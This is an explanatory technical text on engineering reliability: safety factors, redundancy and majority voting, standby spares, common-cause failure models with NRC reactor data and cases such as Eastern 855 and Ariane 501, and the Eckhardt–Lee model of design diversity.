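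Engineers also disagree about whether the safety factor should cover aging. According to the foreword to ASME's 1943 vessel code, the rules were meant to "provide a margin for deterioration in service". By 1969, ASME's analysis-based rules made the designer responsible for protection against corrosion. The bridge team left aging to maintenance. Inspection can justify a smaller margin, and Nowak and Szerszen recommend a β of only 3.0 for an existing bridge that inspectors will evaluate again within five years.

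Within an industry, the consequences of failure affect the safety margin. For new bridges, Nowak and Szerszen recommend a β of 4.0 if the load has only one path through the structure, and 2.75 for secondary parts whose failure would do about a tenth of the damage. But consequences explain little of the difference between industries. The loss of a wing would kill everyone on board, yet aircraft have the smallest safety factor. Aircraft builders have a strong reason to pay for analysis, testing and inspection because a larger factor would add weight.

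### Whether a good record justifies a smaller factor

Better analysis and quality control can justify a smaller safety factor if they remove uncertainty that the larger one covered. They don't necessarily make the product safer, because the manufacturer may use the whole improvement to save steel. The wartime reduction from 5 to 4 is weaker evidence that better methods lead to smaller factors, since its stated purpose was to save steel.

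Bernstein and Yoder, in the history that Oland and colleagues reprint, also cite long satisfactory experience as a reason for smaller factors. But success with a factor of 4 is weak evidence that 3.5 is safe. If tensile strength sets the limit, a vessel with a factor of 4 bursts at its working pressure only when defects have removed more than 75% of its strength. With a factor of 3.5, a loss of 71% is enough, and with 2.4, a loss of 58%. Decades without explosions show that few vessels lost more than 75%, but not how many lost 60% or 70%, because those vessels kept working, as the I-35W bridge did for decades with its thin gusset plates.

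Engineers can get better evidence by testing structures to failure. In the 1970s, researchers at the University of Kansas burst vessels built to the Division 2 rules of the time. Lower and colleagues report calculated margins against bursting of about 2.8 to 3.2 for the test vessels without sharp notches, close to the nominal factor of 3. These tests support the strength formula, but they cannot show how many vessels in service have corroded or contain bad welds.

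Experience with products that already use a smaller safety factor is more relevant to adopting that factor than experience with products that use a larger one. The Air Corps had such evidence for 1.5, and vessels built abroad to higher stresses could provide it for ASME. New evidence can also lead to requirements for more material. Bernstein and Yoder note that the code committees have sometimes had to lower the permitted stresses at high temperatures significantly after analyzing new data.

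## Redundancy: what spare components buy when failures are independent

Suppose a hoist has to lift 10 tons. One builder uses a single thick cable that can hold 20 tons, and another uses four thin cables that can hold 5 tons each. Both hoists contain about the same amount of steel and have a safety factor of two. If a hidden flaw snaps the thick cable, the load falls. If it snaps one of the thin cables, the other three can still hold 15 tons. The second hoist has redundancy as well as margin, because it has more cables than it needs.

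Redundancy depends on margin, because the surviving parts have to carry the whole load. Two of the thin cables could just hold ten tons, so neither would be a spare. Dividing the steel also doesn't protect against overload, because a load of 25 tons would break either hoist. Engineers call a structure fracture-critical if a single broken part can make it collapse, and Wikipedia's *Redundancy (engineering)* lists the Silver Bridge among the bridges that collapsed for lack of redundancy.

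Engineers can make a part stronger by making it thicker, but they can't protect a calculation that way. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) know of no general way to protect arithmetic inside a computer except to run several copies of the hardware.

### Pairs, trios and votes

In active redundancy all the units run all the time, like an airliner's engines, while in standby redundancy a spare takes over only when a running unit fails. STAR, an experimental self-repairing computer from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, kept its spare processors and memories switched off until they were needed, according to NASA.

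A *k*-out-of-*n* system works as long as at least *k* of its *n* units work. An aircraft that has three engines and can fly on two is a two-out-of-three system. Malaiya (2020), in *Reliability Analysis Pt 2*, gives the general formula for identical units that fail independently. If each unit works with probability R, the chance that exactly *i* of them work is

C(n, i) × Rⁱ × (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* units from *n*. Adding up the results for every *i* from *k* to *n* gives the system's reliability.

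For a pair in which either unit is enough, a failure chance of p becomes p², so 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 10,000. A two-out-of-three system fails if all three units fail, with probability p³, or if exactly two fail, which can happen in three ways and has probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is

3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.01 this is about 0.0003. Three voting units therefore fail about three times as often as the pair, although they cost more. But the pair's figure assumes that something can always identify the working unit. If two computers disagree, comparing them shows only that one is wrong, whereas with three the majority is probably right.

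Voting lowers reliability if each unit is more likely to fail than to work. Malaiya compares this to democracy, where majority rule helps only if individual voters are more likely to be right than wrong.

### Missed actions and false ones

Protection systems can fail by not acting in an emergency or by acting when nothing is wrong. Suppose each sensor in a shutdown system misses 1 emergency in 100 and has a 1 in 100 chance of getting stuck on a false alarm in a given year.

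| Arrangement | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a false shutdown in the year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two sensors, either can act | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 100 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three sensors, any two can act | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Four sensors, any two can act | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |

With two sensors, the designer can make either missed emergencies or false actions much rarer, but only by doubling the rate of the other. Two-out-of-three voting makes both errors more than 30 times rarer than with one sensor. This is worth the price of a third sensor in a reactor, where a missed shutdown could damage the core and a false one stops the plant from selling power. If a false action does almost no harm, two sensors that can each act alone are cheaper and miss fewer emergencies.

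Each of Sizewell B's protection systems uses the arrangement in the last row. If technicians take one of the four channels out of service for testing and the other three still vote by the same rule, the system temporarily becomes two-out-of-three.

### Three units can fail sooner than one

In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann proposed feeding the same data into several identical machines and accepting the majority's result. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (1962), Lyons and Vanderkulk worked out how to apply the idea to space and military computers, which nobody could repair while they were running.

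They found a limit that holds even if failures are perfectly independent. If each unit has a constant failure rate λ, its reliability after *t* hours is e^(−λt), and a two-out-of-three system has a reliability of

3e^(−2λt) − 2e^(−3λt)

The two are equally reliable when each unit has a 50% chance of still working, which happens at 0.69 of a unit's mean life. After that, the single unit is more reliable.

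| Running time, as a share of one unit's mean life | One unit has failed | Two-out-of-three system has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in a million |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 69% |
| 1.4 | 75% | 85% |

Saltzer and Kaashoek explain this with an imaginary aircraft that needs two of its three engines. Each engine runs for 6,000 hours on average before it fails. Three engines together accumulate 6,000 hours of running in 2,000 hours of flight, so the first failure comes after 2,000 hours on average. The remaining two take another 3,000 hours to accumulate 6,000 more, so the aircraft lasts 5,000 hours on average, five sixths as long as a single engine.

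On a six-hour flight, the three-engine system is still over 300 times less likely to fail than a single engine. Mean life is a poor guide to reliability on such short missions. Malaiya calculates that if users need 95% reliability from units with a mean life of one year, a single unit can run for about 0.05 years (about 19 days) and a voting trio for 0.145 years (about 53 days).

Adding more voting units doesn't remove the limit. The University of Houston-Clear Lake's *N-Modular Redundancy* shows that as the number of units grows, the mean life of a majority-voting system falls toward 0.69 times that of a single unit. By then about half the units have failed, so the majority is lost. Systems that need only one working unit last longer, but their mean life grows slowly as units are added. On average, a system of ten units lasts 2.9 times as long as a single unit, and a system of a hundred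 lasts only 5.2 times as long.

Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed voting more often inside the machine. Their example was a computer that needed a 95% chance of running for its whole mean life. A single copy would have a 37% chance of lasting that long, and three complete copies with a vote at the end would have only a 31% chance. If the designers divided the computer into 60 equal modules, triplicated each one and put voters between them, the chance would rise to 95%, because two failures would stop the computer only if they hit copies of the same module.

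### Who checks the voter

The 95% figure assumes perfect voters. Suppose three units each fail once in 100 demands, and the one voter that combines their answers fails once in 1,000. The system then fails about 1.3 times in 1,000 demands, compared with 0.3 if the voter were perfect, and most of its failures come from the voter. Even with perfect units, the system would still fail once in 1,000 demands. Von Neumann had already pointed out that a machine with a single output can't be more reliable than the last component before that output.

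Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore triplicated the voters too. When they assumed a reliability of 0.999 for each module's voting circuitry, the computer needed 67 modules instead of 60 to reach 95% reliability, and about 3.2 times as much hardware as a single copy. Dividing the computer into 1,000 modules would give the highest reliability, 98.8%, but would take about six times the hardware. With more modules than that, the added voters would fail often enough to make the computer less reliable.

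Something must still combine the three outputs at the end of the chain. Saltzer and Kaashoek recommend leaving the final vote to whatever uses the result. In their example of a three-engine aircraft, the propellers serve as the voter, since the two working engines overpower the dead one without a separate device to choose between them.

Von Neumann got around the limit by carrying every signal on a large bundle of lines and counting it as a "yes" if at least 93% of them were active. He calculated that each bundle would need about 14,000 lines for a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes to run for eight hours between errors, if each basic component gave a wrong output once in 200 operations. He considered this impractical with the technology of the time. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that redundancy greatly improves a system that is already reliable but does little for an unreliable one, so designers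 should start with the best components and the simplest design they can.

### What repair adds

If a mechanic could replace a failed engine in flight in one hour, Saltzer and Kaashoek's aircraft would last 6 million hours on average instead of 5,000. An engine still fails every 2,000 hours or so. But the chance that one of the other two fails during the one-hour repair is only about 1 in 3,000, so the aircraft gets through about 3,000 such episodes before it loses two engines at once. In general, the mean life of a two-out-of-three system with quick repair is roughly

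(mean life of one unit)² ÷ (6 × mean repair time)

The same formula applies more realistically to computer disks. Three copies of data on disks that each last five years would survive for 3,650 years on average if technicians replaced a failed disk and copied the data in ten hours. If this took ten days, the average would fall to about 150 years. Saltzer and Kaashoek warn that even the first calculation is far too optimistic, because disks can have the same manufacturing flaw or be damaged by the same earthquake, and because a technician may replace the wrong disk or have no spare in stock.

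Because the formula squares the life of one unit, it also magnifies any mistake in estimating that life. Saltzer and Kaashoek give the example of three arithmetic circuits that each make a momentary error every ten seconds. A voter that checks them a billion times a second would let a wrong answer through about once in 500 years. If the circuits made errors 20 times as often as the designer believed, wrong answers would get through 400 times as often, or about once a year.

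Repair can't start until somebody knows about the failure, and redundancy makes failures harder to notice. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe a network of four diodes, which let current flow in one direction only, wired so that the circuit keeps working after one of them fails. Its users have no easy way to tell how many diodes still work. A voting system can have the same problem. After one of three units has failed, the other two have to agree, so with p = 0.01 the system fails about 2 times in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000. Until it does, its output stays correct, so nobody outside can detect the first failure unless the voter reports which unit it has outvoted.

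### Spares that are already dead

A standby spare needs something to detect the failure of the main unit and switch over. Engineers call the chance that both steps succeed the coverage, C. Malaiya gives the reliability of a main unit with one spare as

R₁ + C × R₂ × (1 − R₁)

If a unit and its spare each fail once in 100 demands and the switchover always works, the pair fails once in 10,000. If the switchover works 19 times in 20, the pair fails about 6 times in 10,000. Adding unlimited spares would reduce this only to about 5 in 10,000, because nearly all the remaining failures happen at the first switchover. According to Electronic Design's *Redundancy Promises High Reliability*, the Courier communications satellite failed in space when the mechanism for selecting between two of its redundant systems broke down.

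The spare may also have failed unnoticed long before anyone needs it. If it fails on average once per 100,000 hours, then by the λT/2 rule for idle equipment it is dead about 4% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.4% with monthly ones. If nobody tests it, the chance that it is dead after ten years is 58%.

The spare's usefulness therefore depends partly on the tests. If the main unit also fails once per 100,000 hours, it will fail when the spare has already failed about once in 2.3 million hours with yearly tests, and about once in 27 million hours with monthly tests.

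Testing more often eventually stops helping, because many tests take the spare out of service. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include this downtime in the spare's average unavailability. If each test of the same spare takes two hours, the spare is unavailable 0.6% of the time with monthly testing and 1.3% with weekly testing. Unavailability is lowest when the tests are about 26 days apart. The notes also include a term for defects that the test doesn't check, which no test schedule can reduce.

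A backup generator can start normally and then fail when it has to supply power, so checking only that the engine starts would miss some failures. Idaho National Laboratory's *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, which covers emergency diesel generators from 1998 to 2020, therefore counts failures to start separately from failures after the generator takes on load. Both became less likely over the last ten years of the data, and the generators were also out of service less.

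Aviation regulators call a failure latent if nobody detects it when it occurs. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a change to the rules for large aircraft, acknowledged that the earlier rules did not prevent an aircraft from being certified even if a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. If a design has such a combination, the manufacturer must now show that avoiding it is impractical and limit how likely it is.

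In its guidance, the FAA prefers automatic monitoring to periodic checks. Where monitoring isn't practical, the failure rate multiplied by the longest time the failure could go unnoticed should normally be no more than 1 in 1,000. For a component that fails once per 100,000 hours, this means a check at least every 100 flight hours. If the hidden failure is at that limit, meeting the target of one in a billion for the combination requires that the other component fail no more than about once in a million hours. The FAA allows longer intervals if a check would require complicated work between flights, because a rushed mechanic could introduce a new fault.

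## Common-cause failure: why spare components fail together

Pairs and trios of redundant components achieve their low calculated failure rates only if the components fail independently. In a common-cause failure, two or more components fail within a short time from the same cause, such as a flood, a bad batch of bearings or a careless mechanic.

*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2021) lists four tests that analysts for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) apply before they count a common-cause failure. First, at least two components in the same system of the same plant must fail or deteriorate. Second, this must happen close enough together in time that the system might not do its job. Third, a single cause must be responsible, and some link must expose the other components in the group to it as well. Fourth, the failures must not result from the failure of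 equipment outside the components.

The last test excludes plain dependence. If two pumps draw power from one electrical panel and the panel fails, both pumps stop, but neither is broken. The panel appears on the plant's drawings, so an analyst can model it as a part in series with the pair. Common-cause models are for links that don't appear on the drawings. The boundary is partly a matter of convention. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, give the example of a diesel generator that fails because its fuel tank is empty, which could count as a failure of the generator or of the tank.

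A cascade differs from a common-cause failure because the first failure causes the second. Suppose one of two pumps stops and the other overheats under the whole load. A stronger second pump would have prevented the second failure, but extra strength would not help if a flood submerged both pumps.

Similar components can share a cause through several kinds of link:

| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Design | Both controllers contain the same wrong formula |
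| Manufacture | Both pumps have bearings from one faulty batch |
| Maintenance | A mechanic leaves the same part out of both |
| Location | A burst pipe soaks everything in the room |
| Environment | Debris in the river clogs both water intakes |
| Operators | A faulty procedure tells staff to close the wrong valve on both lines |

One failure can involve more than one link. Wishart and colleagues describe a pump that failed from humidity after a steam leak, because staff had not sealed its control cabinet properly after maintenance. A second pump would fail with it only if staff had also left the second pump's cabinet unsealed and the steam reached it, so breaking either link would prevent the second failure.

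### Eastern Air Lines 855

On May 5, 1983, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011 left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. During the descent, the center engine's oil pressure dropped, so the crew shut the engine down and turned back to Miami. The gauges then showed low oil pressure in the other two engines and no oil in any of the three.

The engines were running out of oil, but the crew suspected the gauges. That would have been a sensible conclusion if failures were independent. Suppose an engine loses its oil on one flight in 10,000. The chance of three independent losses on the same flight would be one in a trillion, so an instrument fault would be a far more likely explanation. One of the two remaining engines stopped, and the other stopped about five minutes later. The aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the center engine. They landed in Miami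 on that engine alone, and nobody was hurt.

Overnight, mechanics had replaced the chip detector in each engine, a magnetic plug that collects metal particles from the oil to give early warning of wear. They installed all three without the rubber rings that seal them. Replacement detectors usually came with the rings already attached, and the mechanics did not check. They turned the engines over to look for leaks, but too briefly to reveal any. A check meant to make each engine more reliable had exposed all three to the same mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the mechanics, their supervisors and Eastern's management, which had not responded effectively to about a dozen earlier incidents with these detectors and seals.

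### Ariane 501

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket first flew on June 4, 1996. It carried two identical inertial reference units, which tracked the rocket's position and orientation for its main computer. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it as a spare. Both used the same software, which came largely from the older Ariane 4.

One routine in that software aligned the units before launch. It had no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because running that long had once made it easier to resume an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown. The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format that cannot hold a value above 32,767. Programmers had identified seven conversions that could overflow, but protected only four to save computing capacity. They expected the values in the other three to stay well within range. Those values did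 so on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast.

About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the number overflowed in the spare unit, which shut down. The active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later and sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data. The computer swiveled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered, began to break up and destroyed itself along with four scientific satellites.

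The inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the shutdown to a habit of preparing only for random hardware failures. Switching to a spare protects against those, but Ariane's spare had the same software fault, so adding more identical spares would not have helped. The board concluded that a ground test of the unit with a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the error.

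### The beta-factor model

In the simplest model of common-cause failure, each component fails with probability *p*. A fraction β of those failures also disable its duplicates, and the remaining 1 − β affect that component alone. Engineers call β the beta factor. It is unrelated to the reliability index, which they also write as β.

A pair can fail in two ways. A shared cause can disable both units, with probability βp, or each unit can fail on its own, with probability (1 − β)p each. The total is approximately

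βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and a beta factor of 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is 0.9 in a million. The pair therefore fails about 51 times in a million, compared with once in a million if the failures were independent. If there are three units and any one is enough, only the second term changes, from a square to a cube.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure if independent | Chance with a beta factor of 5% |
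|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two units, one needed | 1 in a million | 5.1 in 100,000 |
| Three units, two needed | 3 in a million | 5.3 in 100,000 |
| Three units, one needed | 1 in a billion | 5.0 in 100,000 |

The second unit makes failure about 20 times less likely, instead of 1,000 times. The third reduces the remaining risk by less than 2%. The choice between a pair and a voting trio hardly affects the result here, although it matters a lot when failures are independent.

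Shared causes account for most of a pair's failures roughly when β is larger than *p*. For units that fail once in 1,000 demands, that threshold is a beta factor of just 0.1%. The threshold is lower for more reliable units, so a weaker link between them can make the calculation wrong.

A component's beta factor also changes when its independent failure rate changes. Suppose engineers make the independent failures in this example ten times rarer but leave the shared causes alone. Each unit now fails about 1.45 times in 10,000 instead of 10, but the pair still fails about 5 times in 100,000, so the beta factor rises from 5% to 34%. An analyst who kept using 5% would conclude that the pair had become about seven times more reliable, when its reliability had barely changed.

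### The alpha-factor model

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every unit in the group. In reality, a bad batch of bearings might stop two pumps out of four. The alpha-factor model therefore keeps separate counts. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, give the formula for a group of *m* components:

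αₖ = nₖ ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of failure events that disabled exactly *k* components. Suppose that in 100 failure events at plants with three pumps, 97 stopped one pump, two stopped two pumps and one stopped all three. Then α₁ is 0.97, α₂ is 0.02 and α₃ is 0.01. An analyst using the beta-factor model would count the two events that stopped two pumps as losses of all three, and so overestimate the chance of losing every pump.

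An alpha factor is a fraction of failure events, while a beta factor is a fraction of one component's failures. For a pair, α₂ is the fraction of events in which both components fail from a shared cause. The beta factor is between one and about two times α₂, depending on the testing schedule the analyst assumes. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its own analysts, covers both models.

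### What US reactors have recorded

The NRC's database draws on failure reports that plants send to the regulator and to the industry's reporting system. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021) explain in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* that two analysts review each event, a risk analyst checks the results, and outside experts then review them. The classification still depends on judgment. If three pumps deteriorate without failing outright, for example, analysts might record the event as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple.

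Ma and Kvarfordt's revised *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (2022) covers failures from 2006 to 2020. The last column below gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Failure | Independent failures | Common-cause events | α₂ for a pair | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator does not start | 153 | 1 | 0.8% | 0.1% to 2.2% |
| Diesel generator stops running | 182 | 3 | 1.4% | 0.2% to 3.3% |
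| Motor-driven pump does not start | 340 | 4 | 1.1% | 0.2% to 2.6% |

These shares are small but important. If each component fails with probability p = 0.001 and the beta factor is only 1%, a pair fails about 11 times as often as it would if failures were independent.

In fifteen years, all US commercial reactors together had one common-cause event in which generators did not start. Because one event is so little evidence, the analysts combine each count with an average for all types of component. For a pair of components, this is equivalent to adding about half a common-cause event and 22 independent failures to the record. Ma, Zhang and colleagues recommend using a separate average for each type of component, which lowers the estimates for pumps and generators by 10% to 70%.

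The evidence on third units is weaker still. For generators that do not start, α₂ is 0.8% in a group of two and α₃ is 0.3% in a group of three, which suggests that a third generator helps considerably more than the beta-factor model implies. Much of this apparent benefit comes from an assumption about the one recorded event, which involved a pair. To estimate what would have happened in a group of three, the analysts assumed an even chance that the third generator would have failed too, and counted the event as half a double failure and half a triple.

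Common-cause failures have also become rarer. The database contains 164 events from 1997 to 2001, or about 33 a year, and 13 from 2017 to 2020, or about 3 a year. Complete failures, in which a shared cause fully disabled the whole group at once, fell from 25 to 2. A decline in all kinds of failure could explain part of this, but Ma and Kvarfordt's 2021 version puts the average α₂ at about 2% for 1997 to 2015, down from 4% for 1991 to 2005, so common-cause failures declined faster than independent ones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues warn that the shortage of new events will make future estimates harder.

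### Estimates for each cause

When a lapse at a plant leads to a failure, the NRC estimates how much the lapse increased the risk. Plant owners have objected that the usual alpha factors count failures from unrelated causes. They argue that if humidity disabled a pump, failures from maintenance mistakes should not affect the estimate.

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains the database, therefore calculated separate values for component, design, environmental, human and other causes. For pumps that fail to start, Ma, Zhang and colleagues report an α₂ of 1.1% overall, but 1.5% for design causes, 1.9% for human causes and 3.5% for environmental causes.

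Wishart and colleagues, who work for the power industry's research institute and the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, reviewed these estimates and found several weaknesses. The database allows only one cause per event, even when there are at least two, as when a part wears out and inspectors fail to replace it. Its coding is also inconsistent. Analysts attributed one common-cause event to a manufacturing error but one of its three component failures to wear. Only two common-cause events have an unknown cause, compared with about 438 independent failures, probably because analysts investigate shared failures more thoroughly. This makes unknown causes look unlikely to disable several components.

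Dividing so few events among five causes also makes the estimates extremely uncertain. About a quarter have an error factor above 20, meaning the true value could plausibly be 20 times higher or lower than the central estimate. For one in twenty, the error factor is above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would drop every estimate with an error factor above 20 and ask experts for their judgment where analysts still need a number. The industry has an interest in how the NRC calculates these risks, but the NRC's own researchers reach a similar practical conclusion. Ma, Zhang and colleagues prefer estimates by type of component to estimates by cause.

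Extreme environmental stress is a clearer case. From 2006 to 2020 it led to 21 common-cause events and about 64 independent failures, which gives an α₂ of about 22%, more than ten times the average. In many of these events, debris clogged the screens on cooling-water intakes. Wishart and colleagues argue that analysts should not treat such failures as random, because a storm that clogs the screens may also force the reactor to shut down. The spares are then most likely to fail when the plant needs them, and an average over all demands does not show this.

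### What each defense leaves untouched

**Separation** means putting duplicates in different rooms, behind fire barriers or at different heights. It protects against local hazards such as a burst pipe, but a large enough hazard can still reach all of them, as when the 2011 tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi. Separation also doesn't protect against a shared design mistake. Ariane's two inertial units would both have shut down even if they had been at opposite ends of the rocket.

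**Staggered maintenance** means working on duplicates at different times, preferably with different people. If Eastern's mechanics had replaced one detector per night, the first missing seal would probably have disabled only one engine on one flight, and the airline would have known to check the others. Staggering also helps technicians find hidden faults sooner. Suppose they test two standby pumps once a year each. If they test both on the same day, a shared fault that develops between tests goes unnoticed for six months on average. If they alternate, testing one pump every six months, they find it after three months on average, provided they then check the other pump too. But staggering doesn't help them find a mistake that the tests cannot reveal, and they will eventually apply a wrong procedure to every unit.

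Buying spare components from different suppliers protects against a bad batch or one manufacturer's design mistake. It doesn't help if the fault is in a bearing both suppliers buy or a specification both work from. It also means mechanics have to work with two sets of parts and instructions, which they can mix up.

Components that work on different principles share fewer causes of failure. A reactor may have one emergency pump driven by an electric motor and another by a steam turbine, so a loss of electricity or a motor defect does not stop both. But both pumps may still draw water from the same tank, and the same operators may turn both off. Even separately written programs can share faults.

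The NRC's analysts also record which defense might have prevented each event. Ma and Kvarfordt's revised report lists better maintenance most often, followed by changes to the connections between components, more monitoring and more diversity. It lists physical barriers much less often. Barriers may still be important, because reactors already have many of them and the database cannot include the failures they prevented.

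### A number for causes nobody has thought of

Critics can fairly say that a beta factor gives false precision to unknown causes. A value of 5% looks like a measurement, but the right value for Ariane's software error was 100%, which no record of earlier failures could have revealed. The NRC's analysts have gradually moved the start of their nuclear data from 1980 to 2006, partly because the older years contained many more events. This makes the data more representative of today's plants, but it excludes rare causes that last occurred in the 1980s.

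The beta factor is based on past failures, whatever their cause, so it includes causes that nobody foresaw. Leaving it out is also a guess, because it assumes a beta factor of zero, and past failures show that the real value is higher.

Some conclusions also don't require a precise beta factor. If the beta factor in the earlier example could be from 1% to 10%, the pair fails between 1 and 10 times in 100,000. Across that range, assuming independence gives an estimate at least ten times too low, and adding a third identical unit removes at most about 9% of the risk. An engineer can safely decide to look for shared causes before buying another spare, but can't use these numbers to claim that a pair fails exactly 5 times in 100,000. For a new design, or for identical copies of a program, there are no failure records to support even the range.

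## Design diversity: why separately built versions share faults

Another copy of Ariane's software would not have saved the rocket, but a different program might have. This is the idea behind design diversity. Littlewood and colleagues think Charles Babbage was probably the first to propose it for computing, when he recommended using two human computers in 1837.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses "diversity" only for redundant systems or components whose differences make common-cause failure less likely. Electropedia's *diversity* (2014) is broader, covering any two ways of achieving an objective.

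The word "independent" can describe how programs are developed or how they fail. Two teams develop their programs independently if they don't communicate, but they may still produce similar designs by picking the same textbook algorithm. Even programs with different designs may not fail independently, because two unlike algorithms may both go wrong when a sensor reads zero. Engineers can multiply the two failure probabilities only if the failures themselves are independent.

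A project manager can keep the teams apart and hope that they make different mistakes. The manager can also impose differences, such as a different programming language or test method for each team, which researchers call forced diversity. Functional diversity means that the channels use different measurements or physical principles. In the IAEA's example, a reactor shuts down if either the pressure or the temperature passes its limit.

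Functional diversity helps if a pressure sensor sticks, because the temperature channel doesn't use that sensor. But Littlewood and colleagues regard functional diversity as a special kind of forced diversity, and they want positive evidence before anyone claims that design faults in the two channels rarely coincide. For instance, a very fast accident might be hard to program for in both channels.

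### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even versions from perfectly isolated teams should be expected to fail together more often than if their failures were independent. Their model treats developing a version as a random draw from all the programs a team might write for a given specification, some more likely than others.

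The difficulty θ(x) of a demand *x* is the chance that a program drawn in this way fails on it. If 1,000 teams each wrote the program and ten of their versions failed on a particular demand, that demand's difficulty would be about 1%.

Two isolated teams make two separate draws, so both of their programs fail on demand *x* with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows which demand will come next, so the next step is to average over all demands, counting each according to how often it occurs. A single version fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty. A pair fails together with probability E[θ²], the average of the squares. By the definition of variance,

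E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability that both versions would fail if they failed independently. The variance can't be negative and is zero only if every demand is equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty makes the average pair fail together more often than it would under independence.

Suppose two versions each fail 1% of the time on the hardest tenth of demands and never on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1 × 0.01 of all demands, or one in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands. They actually do so on 0.1 × 0.01² of demands, or once in 100,000, which is ten times as often. The rate is higher because version A fails only on hard demands, and on those version B fails once in 100 times instead of its overall rate of once in 1,000.

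The result depends heavily on how concentrated the difficulty is. In each row below, a single version fails once in 1,000 demands.

| Share of demands that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard demand | Chance that both versions fail |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

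In the last row, every team makes the same mistake, so the second version does not improve reliability. An engineer therefore can't use the failure rate of single versions to predict how much a second version will help.

As the model predicts, experiments have found that separately built programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), for example, two or more AI-written programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies to hardware under varying stress. If two pumps fail mainly on the hottest days, heat corresponds to the difficulty of an input, and the pumps fail together more often than they would under independence, even if neither affects the other.

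Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how varying difficulty affects majority voting. In one hypothetical population, a single version fails about twice in 10,000 demands, and no demand has a difficulty above 10%. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion would take five voting versions if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen when difficulty varies.

Adding versions can make failure more likely on demands that most programs get wrong. If a demand has a difficulty of 60%, a single version fails on it 60% of the time, and a majority vote of three versions fails 65% of the time. With a very large number of versions, the majority is almost always wrong. Such demands limit how much reliability can be gained by adding versions.

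### When different demands are hard for each method

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods. A method includes things like the programming language, the tools and the way the team tests its work. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance that both versions fail is

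E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard under both methods, and negative if demands that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other. When it is negative, joint failures are rarer than they would be if the versions failed independently.

Suppose each method has its own set of hard demands, making up a tenth of all demands, and versions built with that method fail on these 1% of the time and never on the rest. Two versions built with different methods can then both fail only on demands that are hard for both methods.

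| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | Chance that both versions fail |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half | 1 in 200,000 |
| One in ten | 1 in a million, as under independence |
| None | Zero |

In the last row, each version still fails once in 1,000 demands, but the pair never fails, because on every demand at least one of the two difficulties is zero.

Nobody can count on negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify claiming it, since measuring it would require many programs from each method. They mention one experiment that showed a negative correlation, but call the case "rather contrived".

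The model does offer a weaker guarantee that, on average, a mixed pair fails no more often than the mean of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, put this more loosely, describing the Eckhardt–Lee result as the worst case. If the methods are about equally good, mixing them is unlikely to make the pair less reliable.

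If one method is much worse, mixing methods can make a pair less reliable. Suppose B's versions fail on 5% of all demands, while A's fail on 1% of their hard tenth, as before. A mixed pair fails on 5 in 100,000 demands and an all-A pair on 1 in 100,000, so a second A version is the better choice even though it shares the first one's weaknesses.

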